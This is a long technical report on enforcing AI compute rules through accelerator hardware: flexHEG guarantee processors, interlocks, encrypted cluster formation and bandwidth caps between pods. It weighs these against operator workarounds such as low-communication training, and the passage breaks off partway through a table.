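# Enforcing usage rules on AI accelerators by cutting communication or limiting power

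## What would it take for an AI chip to enforce rules on its own operator?

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic used in AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google designs its own, the TPU. AI companies train their largest models on thousands of accelerators at once, then run the finished models on similar machines. The operator of a chip is the company or state that possesses and runs it.

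Several research groups have proposed fitting accelerators with a control that the operator cannot switch off. When the operator breaks a rule, or lacks permission, the control would cut the chip's communication, limit its power or speed, or stop it altogether. Some consumer devices already use weaker versions of this idea. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms prevent unauthorised applications from being installed. Such a control is harder to secure on a data-centre accelerator, because the person trying to get round it may work for a government.

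Interest in chips comes partly from how governments already regulate AI. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Even a reliable check helps only if somebody can punish the offender. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that enforcement on the chip could still work where deterrence fails, against terrorist organisations that are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

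### The parts of a cluster

The NVL72, which Nvidia introduced in 2024, is a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation accelerators. It contains everything such a control might act on. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes its layout. Each tray carries four accelerators and two host processors, the ordinary CPUs that load programs and send the accelerators instructions. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each accelerator hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate results while the chip works on them.

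NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect, links the tray to nine switches in the same rack, which let any of the 72 accelerators exchange data with any other. Network interface controllers (NICs) connect the tray to the wider data-centre network and, through its optical cables, to other racks. A separate front-end network handles internet traffic and access to stored files. Staff monitor the hardware through a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own network. Power passes through the rack's supply units and then through regulators on each board. One Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the accelerators in a full rack can draw about 86 kilowatts.

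Connections get slower with distance from the chip. On the H100, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, Petrie and Aarne put memory traffic at about 3 terabytes per second, NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second and the route to the broader network at 128 gigabytes per second. Inspecting all the traffic on a connection is therefore easier further from the chip, but less of the chip's traffic gets that far. Large training runs do use these outer connections. Meta trained the biggest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which would fill more than 200 racks of the NVL72's size and had to keep exchanging results throughout.

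### Measuring, deciding, acting

Enforcing a rule on a chip requires measuring how the operator is using it, deciding whether that use breaks the rule, and acting on the chip if it does. A limit on the size of a training run, say 10²⁶ FLOP, shows how different these three tasks are.

Measuring a run is difficult because no single chip performs all of it. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, a component on each accelerator's data path counts the operations performed locally, starting from zero after a power cycle that wipes the memory. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the component attaches its log of counts. The receiving component adds any sources that are new to its own log and, for sources already listed, keeps the higher count. Every result therefore comes with a record of all the computing that could have contributed to it. The log needs a separate entry for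 each chip because a single total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. B's total is 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, the log shows 5,000 operations when only 3,000 were performed. For a million sources, the full log takes up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally send each other.

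Comparing the sum with the ceiling is trivial, but defining where a run begins and ends takes thought. An operator could stop just below the limit, export the half-trained model, and feed it back in as "data" for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest admitting outside data only if an auditor has inspected it or a record proves that it existed some months earlier. They estimate that with a three-month delay, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP through repeated restarts. Small amounts of unexplained data could be allowed if the log kept track of them.

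Other rules are much harder for a chip to enforce. Petrie and colleagues concede in their 2025 overview that a chip cannot tell whether a user searching a computer system for vulnerabilities means to fix them or exploit them, because the computation is the same.

Finally, the system must act on its decision. In the example with the 10²⁶ ceiling, it halts. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a more selective response, in which a small processor beside each accelerator withholds permission only for the step that would merge several results into a total above the threshold. Trusted operators hold licences for a higher limit. In either case, measuring and deciding can constrain an unwilling operator only if the accelerator then stops, slows down or loses contact with its neighbours. This report focuses on that action and covers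 measuring and deciding where they limit what it can achieve.

### Proving the past, preventing the future

For verification, an operator might use a chip's records to prove that no training run on its machines has exceeded the size limit. This constrains the operator only if someone will respond when it fails to provide that proof. Enforcement prevents the violation because the hardware will not carry out an oversized run, even if the operator is willing to accept the penalty.

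Software on the host processor can help verify what an operator ran, but it cannot enforce limits on the operator. Many modern processors can set up a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which the hardware signs a record of the software and data that the operator loads. The signing keys stay in secure hardware memory, so the record is hard to forge, and an auditor with the full logs can check what ran. But the operator chooses what the host runs and can exceed the ceiling by loading ordinary software with no checks in it. The accelerators will work just as well, and although the auditor may later notice a gap in the records, the model will already have been trained.

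The operator has less freedom to change firmware, the low-level code inside the chip's own components. A chip with secure boot loads only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the operator cannot easily substitute its own. Petrie and Aarne point out that this could make host software part of an enforcement scheme after all. Only the firmware would be able to stop the chip, and it would do so unless it received a periodic licence (a signed permission to keep running). The regulator would issue the licence only after auditors had received clean evidence from the host.

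A chip needs stronger physical protection to prevent future violations than to prove past compliance. Security researchers distinguish covert adversaries, who break rules only if they expect to stay undetected, from overt ones, who break them openly. Verification only has to deal with covert adversaries, because a state that has openly abandoned an agreement has no reason to prove compliance. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for verification, provided inspectors check it. Enforcement also has to work against overt adversaries. An operator that no longer cares about inspectors can open the machine and try to remove the control, and an enclosure that only reveals tampering will not stop it.

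### The flexHEG design and where it could sit

The proposal that works out these requirements in most detail, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. In the stronger versions, it controls an interlock, a component on the data path that all traffic must pass through. It checks the data it observes against a set of rules, signs claims that the operator can show to others, and can restrict the accelerator. Its designers want it to be open source, which is realistic for a small separate chip but much less so for an accelerator whose design contains trade secrets. It also needs a reliable clock and a source of random numbers, and it must be fairly fast. A Blackwell chip contains 192 identical computing blocks,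 so the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power to double-check the work of one block.

The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that it was breached, while a tamper-responsive one detects the breach as it happens and wipes the secret keys or disables the chip. The largest open question about the design is whether any enclosure can withstand an attack by a state.

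FlexHEG responds differently to rule violations and to tampering. When the operator breaks a usage rule, the guarantee processor blocks or slows the accelerator, and it can lift the restriction once the operator complies. Tampering with the enclosure triggers permanent disablement, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses on the chip. This separation seems right because both rule checks and tamper sensors will sometimes raise false alarms, and losing working time to a mistaken block is less serious than losing the accelerator. In the 2025 version, destruction is optional, and Petrie and colleagues want the tamper response to be wholly separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

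The control need not be a new chip on the accelerator's board. Petrie and Aarne discuss a range of positions:

| Place | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's own die | Signals inside the chip are hard to alter | Needs the chip's designer and years of lead time |
| In a chiplet, a separate piece of silicon beside the die | Close to the data, with a design that outsiders can audit separately | Space is tight, and the designer must still cooperate |
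| In the high-bandwidth memory | Direct access to the model's working state | Today's memory has little or no programmable logic |
| In firmware on existing processors | Quick to deploy, even on chips already in use | Only as secure as the chip already is, and hard for outsiders to audit |
| In the NIC | On the path between servers, and replaceable | NVLink traffic inside the rack does not pass through it |
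| In the management module | Easy to swap, and already reads power use | Off the main data path, so false readings are easier to feed in |
| At the rack, the network switch or the whole building | Needs little integration with each chip | One breach exposes many accelerators |

The need for repairs is another drawback of larger enclosures. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults accounted for 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A rack that nobody may open would need spare accelerators inside from the start.

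Building the enforcement hardware into the accelerator die would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it takes one to four years to get a change into all the leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips drop out of frontier development. If a manufacturer had begun in April 2025, when they published, the new chips would have replaced the older ones sometime between early 2029 and early 2033. They wanted hardware ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which explains their interest in the NIC. Amazon already puts its own NICs into its NVL72 systems, so a third party could plausibly supply one with a guarantee processor in it. Cost is also a constraint. They roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required the hardware, and 20% if it had high-level backing.

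### Where the idea came from

The flexHEG proposals build on two reports from January 2024, both written with American export controls in mind. One was *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation. According to Ansari's summary, one of its proposals would let an accelerator communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of approved partners, and another would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. The other, the CNAS report, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and any required licence were up to date. CNAS thought leading firms could build adequate versions in 18 months to four years.

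In August 2024, a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, cited both reports and set requirements that went beyond either. First, there must be no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the chip usable, even through sophisticated physical tampering. Second, decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo's design had four layers: a secure processor (later called the guarantee processor), the inputs it needs to determine compliance, tamper detection with on-device enforcement, and a power source that keeps the protection running when the machine is unplugged.

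The interim report by Petrie and colleagues followed on 23 August 2024. In a table, it rates the design against 18 objectives, the fourth of which is that the system can control the GPU. According to the report, rules can be enforced "by preventing external communications or by throttling power access", and other methods might be combined with these for robustness. The RAND paper had already described similar measures, limiting a chip to approved partners and slowing down the GPU. Blocking communication was further along than throttling power, since the interim report has a section on the interlock that could block a chip's communication but none on how to throttle its power. A proof of concept was under construction at the time, from off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, but its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

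The three-part report of April 2025, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is more cautious about enforcement. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author, came up with the original concept, in which chips would apply an internationally agreed set of rules by themselves, without reporting to any authority or revealing their location. Petrie and colleagues came to see key aspects of this as probably infeasible, at least at first. Many safety properties are too vague for a chip to check, nobody could justify that much trust in untested hardware, and states might see binding rules as a breach of their sovereignty. The 2025 overview therefore treats enforced rules as one possible configuration and pure verification as a major alternative. The technical volume still lists control over accelerator use among its design goals, and *International Security Applications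 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers uses between states.

In April 2026, Ansari rated flexHEG's verifiable claims and hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, and rated communication limits built into the chip one step lower, as speculative.

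## How can an accelerator's communication be blocked or restricted to approved partners?

An accelerator needs a host processor to send it instructions and a connection to deliver its results, and it usually splits the work of a large model with other accelerators. Cutting any one of these connections stops some kinds of work but not others.

### What each cut stops

On an H100 server, the accelerator receives all new instructions from the host over a standard connection called PCIe. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how often a chip needs them. Their test program imitated a language model writing eight texts at once on a B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator. Each step added one token (a word or part of a word) to every text, took about 2.6 milliseconds and needed about 181 separate commands from the host.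 The host can record a whole step and have the chip replay it, but each replay still needs one command from the host. If the link stopped working, the chip would finish its queued work and fall idle, within milliseconds if only a step or two were queued.

After the host link is cut, an accelerator would run out of instructions long before it ran out of data. The model's weights stay in its memory, and at four bytes per token, one gigabyte holds 250 million tokens of training data. Cutting the link therefore stops ordinary software quickly, but an operator who expected the cut could load a program that repeats without new commands, and the chip could then go on computing for as long as it had power.

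Cutting the interconnect between accelerators works even faster on a model that spans several chips. Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model, splits every layer across the chips, which must combine their partial results before they start the next layer. The test program had 36 layers, so at its pace a chip would reach the next exchange in less than 0.1 milliseconds and wait there. A model that fits on one chip would run as before, and such a model can now be large. Asad and Grunseid ran one with 120 billion weights on a single B200, which produced about 2,600 tokens per second across 64 simultaneous requests. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that accelerators running larger models could exchange data through PCIe and the host instead, though more slowly. It suggests adding delay to PCIe to make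 this less attractive.

The data-centre network matters most to training runs that cover many racks. Typically, each group of accelerators processes different data, and the groups average their changes to the weights after every step. A rack that lost the network would finish its current step and then stall, probably within seconds. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, eight B200s took about 14 seconds per step on a model with 41 billion weights. The operator could then run a smaller job on the isolated rack, since NVLink would still connect its 72 accelerators. A rack with its training data on local drives could also keep training if it lost the front-end network, which connects it to stored files.

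Cutting off internet access would immediately disconnect remote customers but would not affect a training run inside the building. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues wanted operators to be able to run governed chips with no outside connection.

A control can also slow a link without cutting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes capping the bandwidth between groups of chips. The cap would make joint training very slow but still allow inference (running a finished model), because the text going in and out needs little bandwidth.

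### Starving the chip and holding its results

Blocking incoming traffic keeps new instructions from reaching the chip, so computation stops once the chip has finished the work in its queue. The results of that work can still leave unless outgoing traffic is also blocked. Blocking outgoing traffic takes effect immediately, however much work the operator has queued. The chip may keep computing, but its results cannot reach customers or other accelerators.

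If a control blocks only incoming traffic, an operator who breaks a rule near the end of a long training run may still be able to send the nearly finished weights out of the accelerators' memory and continue the run on other machines. Blocking outgoing traffic as well leaves the operator with only the last saved copy. The operator can't recover the newer weights by switching the accelerators off, because the memory loses its contents without power.

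The saved copy is still a problem because it left the chip before the violation. Petrie and colleagues propose that once a model has used more than a set amount of computing, the chip would encrypt any weights it exports so that only other governed chips could decrypt them. The operator could make unlimited backups, but they would be useless on ordinary accelerators. A company could also encrypt a model for particular chips its customers own, which would make the weights harder to steal.

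Restricting outgoing data blocks the transfer of model weights more effectively than it blocks answers. The weights of a large model take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, while an answer takes up a few kilobytes. A control that lets out unencrypted data at a very low rate can still keep the weights from being copied out, but it cannot stop people from using the model. Stopping inference requires blocking almost all output or keeping instructions from reaching the chip.

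### The interlock

Blocking traffic in either direction requires a component that the traffic cannot avoid, and the interlock is meant to be that component. Petrie and Aarne argue that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. If all instructions and data have to pass through the interlock, closing it isolates the chip, whatever the circuits inside are doing. The interlock's designers do not need the accelerator's blueprints or have to trust the usage figures it reports, and they could adapt the interlock to a new make of accelerator fairly quickly.

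The interlock must cover every communication path. An H100 has both PCIe and NVLink connections, so an interlock on only one leaves the other open. The accelerator must also be unable to work without its interlock. Petrie and colleagues worry that someone could divert chips from the supply chain before a separate guarantee processor is attached. They suggest pairing each accelerator cryptographically with its guarantee processor so that a stolen or diverted accelerator would not run alone.

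Treating the chip as a black box is more of a handicap when the system has to decide whether to block communication. Each accelerator in a huge training run seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The pattern of data moving between chips reveals the run, and an interlock is well placed to monitor that pattern.

The amount of traffic the interlock must handle depends on where it sits. Cutting the connection between an H100 and its memory would stop the chip most abruptly, because even queued work needs memory. But there is very little space for an interlock there, and any delay it adds would slow the computation. It would also have to handle about 3 terabytes per second, more than three times the rate on NVLink and over 20 times the rate on PCIe, which carries the host's instructions and the traffic to the wider network.

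*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about network taps, which copy traffic for later inspection. Tapping a chip's memory or NVLink connections would be very difficult. NICs and network switches would be easier to tap because they carry only around 100 gigabytes per second, have more open specifications and are replaceable parts. Interlocking is harder than tapping because an interlock has to pass or block every byte rather than just record random samples. An interlock's makers may also have to upgrade it whenever the links get faster. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer to give the guarantee processor access to a simple buffer on the data path and leave high-speed data transfer to existing hardware.

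### Replacing the network card

The network interface card (NIC) is the most practical place to retrofit an interlock. Nvidia's ConnectX-8, a recent model, already handles up to 100 gigabytes per second and contains programmable processors and encryption circuits. Ansari considers near-term limits on cluster size feasible in infrastructure outside the chip, but not in the chip itself.

Amazon's Nitro system is the main precedent for a security boundary at the network interface card (NIC). Amazon rents virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share physical servers, to customers who have no reason to trust each other. Nitro helps keep these machines apart by moving security-sensitive operations onto a separate card at the network interface. It shows that such a boundary can work at the scale of a large cloud company. But Nitro protects Amazon's customers from one another,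 while a NIC for enforcing rules on AI would have to restrain Amazon itself, which designs Nitro and runs the data centres.

Research on network cards for untrusted data centres is closer to that problem. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network card built around a small, mathematically verified hardware core, for use in clouds where any machine might misbehave. Even with a suitable card, cloud companies would have to give up some of their own equipment. Petrie and Aarne note that the largest ones already have custom hardware and protocols for managing and encrypting their networks, and that replacing these would be possible but costly.

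A NIC can block only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes the host's instructions to accelerators in the same server and NVLink traffic within the rack. Blocking all traffic at the NICs would prevent 16,000 accelerators from training a model together, but the accelerators in each rack could still work together as a powerful computer.

This gap may be tolerable for training. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each B200 sustained about 630 trillion operations per second when training without encryption. At that rate, a rack of 72 would need about seven years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The gap is much more serious for inference, because Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion weights on just eight B200s. To stop such a model's answers from getting out, the control would need to cover the front-end network as well as the connections between racks. An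 NVL72 tray also has slots for up to eight drives, so the physical enclosure would have to surround the tray or the rack.

The retrofit also works poorly with Nvidia's existing confidential computing mode, which encrypts data on its way to and from the accelerator. A NIC can normally read and write an accelerator's memory directly, which would help a guarantee processor in the NIC inspect the work, but the mode blocks this direct access. Asad and Grunseid found that, in this mode, data for another server had to pass through the host processors at both ends. A new standard, TDISP, should eventually let a NIC and an accelerator share one protected area, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support in mid-2026.

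### Approving partners by controlling keys

Cutting off all communication can't enforce a rule that lets an operator use 1,000 accelerators together but not 10,000. Enforcing that limit requires information about which chips are working together, which no ordinary component has. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a host can detect only its own connections, while NICs and switches can detect only the devices next to them. Management software can show the whole cluster, but the operator controls that software. The researchers suggest encrypting everything that leaves an accelerator and controlling who receives the keys.

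Petrie and Aarne set out a procedure for this, which they call encrypted cluster formation. It uses two kinds of encryption. In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with a device's public key, but only the device's private key can unlock it. This is slow, so the devices use it only to exchange session keys. A session key both locks and unlocks data, and is fast enough for the main traffic. The procedure has seven steps:

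1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, identifying each by a unique number.
2. The guarantee processor at each device works out from this plan which recipients it needs.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
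5. It encrypts this session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. Each recipient unlocks the session key with its private key, and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

Suppose accelerators A, B and C are approved to work together, and the operator plugs in a fourth, D. Even if the cables carry all of A's data to D, D can't decrypt it without a session key. D can't send usable data to the others either, because they hold no session key for D, and the encryption method, AES-GCM, detects messages made with the wrong key. The operator therefore can't change which chips can work together by rewiring the network.

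Each device uses the same session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. If 1,000 accelerators all communicate with one another, they need 1,000 session keys, whereas a separate key for every pair would require 499,500. But an attacker who breaks into one device obtains the session keys of every device that sends to it, and can read or forge those devices' messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but would not keep the data secret. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could also connect clusters that are supposed to be separate.

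Some network switches reduce traffic by adding up results as they pass through. They cannot do this with encrypted data, so these switches would need their own guarantee processors and keys.

The choice in the third step determines how much power anyone has over the cluster. In the centralized version, each guarantee processor sends its list of intended recipients to an outside authority. The authority returns their public keys and a certificate of approval, which may limit bandwidth or time. It can reject a particular combination of chips, and it learns the layout of every cluster before work begins. Petrie and Aarne think this could provide useful transparency between countries. This version also makes the authority a point of failure, since no new cluster can form if its service goes down or it refuses to answer.

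Hardware faults would require frequent approvals from that authority. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped almost nine times a day, and each stop would have needed a new approval if it had required a change of chips.

The local version works without any outside connection, and nobody outside needs to know about the cluster. The manufacturer would normally supply the table of public keys. Nvidia already supports a similar arrangement for customers who want to check offline that their chips are genuine. In an agreement between countries, each party that monitors manufacturing could publish its own table, and others could compare them. But the table only keeps out unlisted chips, so any number of listed accelerators could join together unless the guarantee processors also limited the cluster's size. Removing a chip from the table would take effect only as the other chips received the new version.

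In both versions, the check takes place when the cluster forms. An authority cannot stop a training run halfway through by withholding keys, because the chips already have them. To allow this, the original approval needs a time limit, after which the guarantee processors discard the session keys and apply for approval again.

### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate what share of an H100's total computing power encrypting everything would take. The cipher, AES-256, puts data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Checking for forged messages adds about 25 more, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second, so the share needed for each link is its data rate in bytes per second times 75, divided by 1.98 × 10¹⁵.

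| Traffic | Bytes per second | Encryption operations per second | Share of an H100's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 × 10⁹ | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 11% |
| NVLink | 900 × 10⁹ | 6.75 × 10¹³ | about 3% |
| PCIe | 128 × 10⁹ | 9.6 × 10¹² | about 0.5% |

The paper's calculation for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory rate of 3,000 gigabytes per second, but its result of 0.5% is correct for PCIe's rate of 128 gigabytes per second. The 11% for memory would be needed only if the secure enclosure contained the chip but not the memory. If the enclosure contains both, memory traffic never crosses its boundary.

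These order-of-magnitude figures measure the amount of arithmetic, not the slowdown. Dedicated circuits can encrypt without taking time from the accelerator's main processors. They can also do most of the encryption work before the data arrives, so Petrie and Aarne expect good hardware to add almost no delay.

If full encryption still proved too burdensome, devices could attach genuine signatures to only some blocks of data, chosen by a secret random pattern, and dummy signatures to the rest. Recipients would check a fraction of the genuine ones. If they checked one block in 1,000 overall, someone who forged 10,000 blocks would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going undetected. This method can help detect outsiders who send data into a cluster, but it doesn't control who can receive data from it, because the data would travel unencrypted and an unapproved chip could read it.

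Current accelerators already contain much of the necessary hardware. The H100 has circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic. On the B200, confidential computing mode encrypts the host's command channel, data copied over PCIe, and NVLink traffic between accelerators. Asad and Grunseid compared the same eight-accelerator machine with this mode on and off. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11–18%, depending on the type of transfer. A short message between accelerators took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, so NVLink encryption does not yet achieve the near-zero delay that Petrie and Aarne hoped for.

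The effect on real work depends heavily on how much the chips communicate. With well-configured software, inference on a large model slowed by about 1.5% on four accelerators and 3% on eight. Unmodified software could lose more than a third of its speed even on a single chip, mainly because the accelerator sat idle while it waited for the host. Training steps took 11% longer for one model and 13% longer for another, rising to 24% when the second model used a more compact number format. Asad and Grunseid attribute this slowdown entirely to encrypted traffic between accelerators and do not expect software to remove it.

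Ordinary inference stays well below the 5% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne would consider a significant burden under regulation, but all three training results exceed it. The tests covered only one server, so they don't show how much overhead encryption would add to a training run across many racks.

The remaining obstacle is that the operator controls the encryption. Nvidia built confidential computing to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server, and it is optional. Asad and Grunseid could switch it off for their comparison by changing a setting on each accelerator. To restrict an operator to approved partners, the chip would have to send only encrypted data and accept session keys only through a procedure the operator cannot change.

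## Can a bandwidth limit prevent large training runs?

A cap on the bandwidth between groups of accelerators would slow training far more than inference, because copies of a model in training must keep exchanging updates to billions of weights, while inference only has to move text. Applying the cap doesn't require inspecting the operator's code. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include restrictions on bandwidth or delay. Whether a cap works depends mostly on how far developers can reduce the traffic that training needs.

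### Pods with slow links between them

RAND's 2024 working paper called its version of the idea Fixed Set. The manufacturer would group accelerators into a pod, where they could exchange data at full speed with each other but only slowly with chips outside. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chips should check for altered firmware or extra chips in the pod and stop working if they find either. The speed usually given for the outside connection is 1 gigabyte per second. Ansari traces this figure to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

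A fixed pod is awkward to repair, because a replacement for a broken chip looks like an unauthorised addition. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which each accelerator checks its partners' identities cryptographically and accepts only a set number of them. A regulator could raise the number for an approved project or lower it later, in which case the chips would drop the excess connections. This adds a security risk, because an operator who could forge the regulator's instruction could raise its own cap.

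*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, proposes putting the limit in the networking equipment. Pods of 128 accelerators would connect through devices that have a physical switch with fast and slow positions. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch, and operators could fit the devices to chips they already own. Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than two years to develop. They want to make large training runs about 100 times slower, which they expect to deter operators without making the runs impossible. A state that openly left the agreement could swap the original equipment back in, so this version suits verification better than enforcement.

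### Per chip or per pod

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights. In each training step, every copy of the model computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight giving the direction and size of the proposed change. The copies then average their gradients. At two bytes per number, one gradient is 810 gigabytes. Sending it takes 0.9 seconds at 900 gigabytes per second, the speed of an H100's NVLink connection, and 810 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second.

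Scher and Thiergart estimate that one training step took Meta's pods of 128 H100s about 6.2 seconds. If communication outside the pod were limited to 1 gigabyte per second, a pod would spend over 99% of its time waiting, and the run would take about 130 times as long. The limit would hardly affect sending text, because even a million tokens per second, at four bytes per token, need only 4 megabytes per second.

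This assumes that the whole pod shares the 1 gigabyte per second. Ansari describes the proposal as a limit on communication between chips outside the pod, which leaves unclear whether the cap applies to each chip or to the pod. If each of 256 chips had its own 1 gigabyte per second, each could send a different slice of the gradient, and the exchange would take 3.2 seconds. With 128 chips it would take 6.3 seconds, almost exactly as long as one of Meta's steps. Training software can send the gradients for some layers while the chips are still calculating others. A per-chip cap at this level might therefore barely slow the run, so a useful rule has to limit the pod's total traffic.

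### A limit just above what text needs

Scher and Thiergart derive their own limit from the bandwidth that inference needs. Meta reported that 16 accelerators running the 405-billion-weight model could read about 5,000 tokens per second, which suggests 40,000 for a pod of 128. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so the pod needs 85 kilobytes per second. Ordinary training needs 131 gigabytes per second, about 1.5 million times as much.

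The suggested limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction assumes that an operator can exchange updates 100 times less often and make each exchange 100 times smaller, which would reduce the bandwidth needed for training to 13.1 megabytes per second. Slowing even this kind of training about 100-fold requires a limit near 130 kilobytes per second. At the suggested limit, each 8.1-gigabyte exchange would take 18 hours, after roughly ten minutes of computing.

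Loading the model into the pod at that speed would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let operators turn the switch to its fast position occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could misuse these fast periods to exchange updates, but a pod working at Meta's pace would complete about 28,000 steps between them, while published methods go up to about 500 steps between exchanges.

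Operators could also divide the model's layers among pods, a technique called pipeline parallelism. Each pod then sends the next one its intermediate results for every token, which are much larger than the token itself. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the results for each token consist of 5,000 two-byte numbers, so the limit allows 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results 100-fold would raise this to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

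Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two older A100 accelerators each. Training two small models produced 2–3 gigabytes per second of traffic between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. When one model, with 8 billion weights, exchanged updates only every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Each exchange still caused a burst of 150–200 megabytes per second, which triggered an alarm set at 1 megabyte per second. If that threshold had been a hard limit, sending 16 gigabytes of updates would have taken more than four hours.

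The experiment provides little evidence about security because the monitor, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable", was ordinary software on the operator's own machines. They also did not test compressed updates, which would have produced much smaller bursts.

Their inference figures are a bigger problem for the 1-megabit limit. They estimate that current accelerators running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, can handle up to about 10,000 tokens per second each. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 would need 1.4 megabytes per second, about 11 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Image generation on the small test system produced bursts of 700 kilobytes per second, also well above the limit.

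Raising the limit to 1.4 megabytes per second would remove most of the safety margin. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a training step for such a model takes roughly ten seconds. With the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart assume, training would need about 13 megabytes per second, so the higher limit would slow it only about tenfold. Compressing the text would restore much of the margin. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could shrink to less than one bit each, which would bring the bandwidth the pod needs back down to about 90 kilobytes per second. The regulator would have to require this compression, because operators would otherwise have good commercial reasons to ask for a higher limit.

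### Training with fewer exchanges

The best-known way to train over slow connections is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every pod starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each pod trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for up to 500 steps.
3. Each pod subtracts the old weights from the new ones to find its overall change.
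4. The pods average their changes, update the shared model and start again.

For the 405-billion-weight model, an 810-second exchange every 500 steps averages 1.6 seconds per step. That adds about a quarter to Meta's step time, or almost nothing if the pods keep computing while they send. If DiLoCo works at that size, it alone can defeat a limit of 1 gigabyte per second per pod.

Developers have since added compression, either storing each number in fewer bits (quantization) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification). To lose less information, a pod can keep track of what it left out and add it to a later message. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model in turn while training continues. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that Streaming DiLoCo reduces the bandwidth needed by about 100-fold in total.

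The table shows how these methods have grown. The figures for the first four rows come from Scher and Thiergart and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The Covenant-72B figures come from BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) and from 0G, the company behind a competing method. The Orion-100B figures come from its developer (Cruz, in *Orion-100B*).

| Method or run | How it saves traffic | Weights | Traffic saved | Effect on quality or speed |
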